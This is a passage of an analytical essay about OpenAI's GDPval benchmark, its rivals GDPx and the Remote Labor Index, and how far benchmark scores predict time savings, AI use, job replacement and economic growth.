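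Brand and Burnham questioned whether graders judged the work as a paying client would, and that question is harder to settle. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index were told to take the perspective of a reasonable client. According to the conference version of the GDPval paper, OpenAI's graders ranked deliverables by how well they fulfilled the request, given the reference files. That standard is sensible but narrower, since a client might also ask whether the work could go out without another check, or whether the request was a good idea.

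### SemiAnalysis and GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects to GDPval for almost the opposite reason. In the firm's November 2026 article on GDPx, Kan and colleagues argue that a test of frontier models shouldn't try to mirror the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models pay off quickly, so they call it "a mistake" to base a general test on shares of GDP or official lists of occupations.

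GDPval uses GDP shares only to choose its sectors and doesn't weight the score by them, so the objection is really to the choice of occupations. The objection also rests on a forecast of where the revenue will be, for which the article offers little evidence. Still, it shows that "economically valuable" is ambiguous. OpenAI ranked occupations by what employers now pay people, while SemiAnalysis cares about what customers will pay for AI. Concierges' wages are weak evidence of what customers will pay for AI, and wages don't measure what a new drug or a better chip might be worth.

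Kan and colleagues report that GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains and that 14 outside companies helped build it. It shares software engineering, law and finance with GDPval and adds fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, materials science and "recursive self-improvement" (using AI to improve AI). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

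Kan and colleagues also write that when GDPval came out, "agents weren't really even a thing yet", and that its task design is therefore "woefully inadequate" for current models. The first claim is exaggerated, since OpenAI's models already had tools in September 2025, and with the improved prompt GPT-5 inspected images of its own deliverables in 97% of cases. But GDPval's tasks don't require a model to operate a company's software or keep a long project on track, and today's agents can attempt both.

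GDPval also becomes saturated as it ages, which Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated. They argued that it has no upper limit, since OpenAI could replace the professionals' deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. The test could then keep comparing models with each other, much as GDPval-AA does, but it would no longer compare them with people. The change also wouldn't help with simple tasks that several models already do about as well as anyone could.

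GDPx scores are low partly because its tasks were chosen to be hard. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. A score of 12% therefore does not mean that AI can do only 12% of the valuable work in these fields. Nearly every model scores zero on its finance and legal tasks, yet GPT-5.5 scored highly overall on GDPval, which also includes lawyers and financial analysts. Neither test shows what share of ordinary legal or financial work a model can do.

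Some of the low scores are also due to safety filters, which sometimes block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues write that these blocked requests lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

SemiAnalysis has an interest in this dispute. It wants GDPx to be the world's best test of general agentic ability, and it makes that case in a newsletter with paying subscribers. Its partners are specialized data companies, and a prominent test with very low scores is good advertising for them. The argument about GDPval's age still holds up because GDPval's high scores are public, but the claim that GDPx covers the most valuable work deserves more caution.

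### Narrower wording, but no new version

OpenAI has narrowed its description of GDPval. The abstract of the original paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, from October 2025, refers to "real-world economically valuable tasks". In the 2026 proceedings of ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference, the abstract refers instead to "knowledge-work tasks", and the full paper to "digital knowledge-work tasks", though the paper's title is unchanged. Epoch AI's benchmark directory describes GDPval more precisely still, as "well-specified tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations".

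The conference version also moves the focus on self-contained work to the top of its list of limitations, where the original put the size of the dataset. A new ethics statement warns that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and that employers shouldn't use them to justify decisions about hiring, firing or pay. Peer reviewers may have asked for some of these changes, or the team may have made them on its own. The revised paper describes the tasks more accurately, but the tasks themselves are the same.

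The more interactive version that OpenAI promised does not seem to have appeared. The conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues has newer scores but the same tasks and occupations. The data company Snorkel AI offers a dataset called GDPval+ that it describes as harder and more interactive, but this is not OpenAI's next version. In November 2026 Kan and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a "worthy GDPval successor". They blamed the difficulty of writing the tasks, saying that as models approach the limits of human knowledge, it takes real specialists to make a task that is hard for the right reasons.

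## Whether a high score predicts savings, use or the replacement of workers

When OpenAI published GDPval, it reported that leading models could do the tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than the professionals. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues put the ratios at 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. They divided the professional's working time and wages by the model's computing time and fees, so the ratios leave out the time and wages of anyone who has to check the result. They also estimate that nearly all of the advantage disappears when a professional checks the result and redoes the failures.

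### What checking does to the savings

Suppose a professional gives the task to a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let *H* be the time the professional needs for the task, *M* the model's time, *R* the review time and *w* the model's win rate. The expected time is then

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

On the 220 public tasks, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109 minutes. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%, which gives

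4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The professional saves 44 of 404 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times instead of 90. The cost falls from $361 to about $307, most of it still for the professional's time.

The professional could also ask the model again after each failure. With up to *n* attempts, the expected time is

(*M* + *R*)(1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*)/*w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* *H*.

As *n* grows, this approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, or 291 minutes for GPT-5.

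| Model | Win rate | Speedup without review | One attempt, then redo by hand | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A model's speed is a poor guide to its usefulness here if review time is left out. GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table, but it makes the professional slower. With a single attempt, a model saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28%.

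Newer models are far above that threshold. If GPT-5.5 is about as fast as GPT-5 and its work takes no longer to review, its score of 84.9% would reduce the expected time per task to about 175 minutes, a speedup of 2.3 that saves almost four hours. But even a perfect score would give a speedup of only 3.6, because the review alone takes 109 minutes. Halving the review time for GPT-5.5's work would save almost as much time as a perfect score.

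These estimates could be wrong in either direction. About half of the ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables were "acceptable but subpar", so a professional could often use or repair the work instead of starting over. Patwardhan and colleagues add that people would improve their prompts after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. On the other hand, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, but the formula for repeated attempts gives every attempt the same chance of success.

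The calculation also multiplies the average failure rate by the average task time, although models fail more often on long tasks. For example, GPT-5 might win 50% of the tasks in a half that take 100 minutes each, and 28% in a half that take 708 minutes each. The averages would still be 404 minutes and 39%, but the saving would shrink from 44 minutes to about 11.

Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, which is roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed every one of these, an average loss of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving of $54 per task. The calculation also ignores the expensive mistakes that professionals make.

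### Tasks and jobs

Saving time on a task is also different from replacing the person who does it. Someone has to decide that the task needs doing, agree on it with colleagues, check the result and take responsibility if it is wrong. GDPval tests little of this. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even models with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers do with coding agents.

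Simple arithmetic shows how much the rest of the job matters. If GDPval-like tasks take up a share *s* of someone's working time and AI speeds them up by a factor *k*, the whole job speeds up by

1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *s* at 50% and *k* at 2.3, that is about 1.4. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the figure would be 2.

Employers could still cut jobs even though AI can't do any one person's whole job. At a speedup of 1.4, an employer with a fixed amount of work needs about 28% fewer people. Whether the employer cuts staff depends largely on whether cheaper work attracts more orders. GDPval doesn't measure this effect on demand or *s*, so a score can't show whether labor substitution (the replacement of paid human work by AI) will occur.

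Staff at Epoch AI tested models on their own work, which is closer to a whole job. The tasks, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context themselves. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, none of which met Epoch's standard for its employees.

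Epoch is one small research organization, and a rubric score isn't comparable with a win-or-tie rate. But Epoch's staff know both the work and the models well, so poor prompting is a less likely explanation for weak results.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic impact. Developers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than against people, choose tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmark. The first two reasons don't apply well to GDPval, since it compares models with professionals and uses human graders, but the third might.

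OpenAI puts more weight on how people use the models. Its *Ending the capability overhang* defines the "overhang" as the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it, and gives GDPval as an example of a test that measures the "true capability ceiling". Typical power users on OpenAI's Plus plans use seven times as much of what the company calls "thinking capabilities" as typical users do, and the average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much.

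*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, studies the use of Codex, the company's tool for delegating work to AI agents. It reports that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

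These figures are good evidence that people are giving models longer tasks, but much weaker evidence of what the work is worth. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025, but presumably didn't do 13 times as much useful legal work.

The overhang is probably real, but it can't be the whole explanation if models also fall short for people who use them well. "Capability ceiling" is too strong a term for the results of a test of fully specified tasks.

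### GDPval gains and growth in use

OpenAI has since tested whether GDPval predicts use. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, the economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar study how businesses use the company's most capable reasoning models. The sample came from two paid plans, ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to these models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold, so the most capable models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

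Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 business departments. Where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, the share of use going to frontier models tended to grow faster, with a correlation of 0.34. (OpenAI had evidently run GDPval on GPT-5.6, although it left the score out of that model's launch.)

Squaring the correlation gives 0.12, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. The estimate is uncertain because there are only 19 departments. If they are independent of one another, the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

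The true correlation could be stronger than 0.34, because GDPval has few tasks per occupation, which makes its scores noisy, and noise usually weakens a correlation. The correlation could also have another cause, for instance if technical departments switch to any new model sooner and GPT-5.6 happened to improve most at technical work. The data can support little more than Mokski and Sarkar's conclusion that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but don't capture everything that influences it.

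More use doesn't necessarily mean more value. A request counts the same whether it produces a finished contract or a draft that someone throws away, and users may send extra requests when the model fails.

Usage figures are even weaker evidence of whether AI replaces workers. Everyone in the sample was still using a business account, and use per active user can rise whether a department grows, shrinks or stays the same size. To detect replacement, the study would need to track headcount, hours or spending on outside contractors.

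### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether AI can replace workers, because its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for clients on the marketplace Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The main score, the "automation rate", is the share of projects in which the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

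That standard resembles GDPval's win-or-tie rate, but scores on the two tests are very different. In February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap is just as clear for individual models.

| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | Remote Labor Index automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

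Out of 240 projects, these automation rates correspond to 4, 6 and 15 successes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI gave the July result as 16.1%.)

The type of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval's tasks mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many Remote Labor Index projects involve 3D models, animation, architecture and audio. When Scale Labs analyzed failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% were incomplete. The early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are much closer to GDPval's tasks.

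Brand and Burnham also pointed to the length of the projects, which took freelancers 29 hours on average, compared with seven hours for GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety has since found that success rates on the index do not fall as projects get longer, and may rise slightly. There are too few successes to measure this trend well, but length no longer looks like a good explanation.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed prompts with the "underspecified" briefs that freelancers get. The difference could matter because GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI shortened the prompts. But Scale Labs kept only 240 of 550 projects after filtering them for completeness and other criteria, so their briefs are probably less vague than those for ordinary freelance work.

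The models' working conditions also affect their scores. The first tests had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. In the July tests, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Better conditions therefore account for some of the rise from 4% to 15.8%, but they can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in the same round.

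One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why checking takes so long. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work.

AI can't yet take over this checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models well, so an AI judge can help compare models but is a poor way to decide whether work is ready for a client.

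The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that require direct contact with clients. Its score, like GDPval's, isn't the true automation rate for remote work. A model might replace much of the paid work in one category and none in another.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work on Upwork was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. AI is evidently creating some work for freelancers, but the size of these projects doesn't show how many clients stopped hiring because they could do a job with ChatGPT. Both companies also have a commercial interest in an optimistic conclusion.

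### From a score to the whole economy

Soon after GDPval came out, one online forecaster drew a much bolder conclusion from the first results. The forecaster fitted a trend to just three models, each the best at its release, and warned that the extrapolation was highly uncertain. The trend was a straight line in

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the score, so the odds of success grow by the same factor each year. On this trend, experts would prefer AI's work 75% of the time by mid-2026 and 95% by late 2027. The forecaster concluded that AI could automate most of current US GDP as early as 2027.

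The scores have risen faster than that forecast. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in April 2026, which the trend would not have reached until around the end of the year. The comparison slightly favors the scores, because they include ties, while the forecast was about experts preferring the AI's work. Even so, the forecast used only three data points and predicted GDPval scores better than one might have expected.

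A model that scored 95% on GDPval would still be very far from automating most of the US economy. Workers in the test's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. The rest includes rent, profits and the pay of all other workers, including those who do physical work. Some of that other work is digital too, so a tenth isn't an upper limit on what AI could automate.

Large gains in AI capability don't have to produce explosive economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be massive. Their argument is about AI capabilities in general, but it is also a reason not to treat a GDPval score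 as a growth forecast.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on the US labor market were so far small and somewhat mixed, and that its effects on productivity were small. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists finished most of their analysis in June 2026, about two months after GPT-5.5 came out.

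Young workers may be an exception. In US employment data published in June 2026, job trends for people aged 22 to 25 differed noticeably between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, while the differences were modest for workers as a whole. Across occupations, employment trends were correlated with the use of AI to automate work, but not with its use to assist workers. AI replacing some workers would likely produce this pattern, but a correlation can't establish that this happened.

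None of this refutes GDPval as an early signal, since OpenAI expected economic effects to lag behind capability. But that expectation makes the signal hard to test. Unless someone specifies how large an effect a given score should have and when it should appear, weak economic data can always be explained as a delay.
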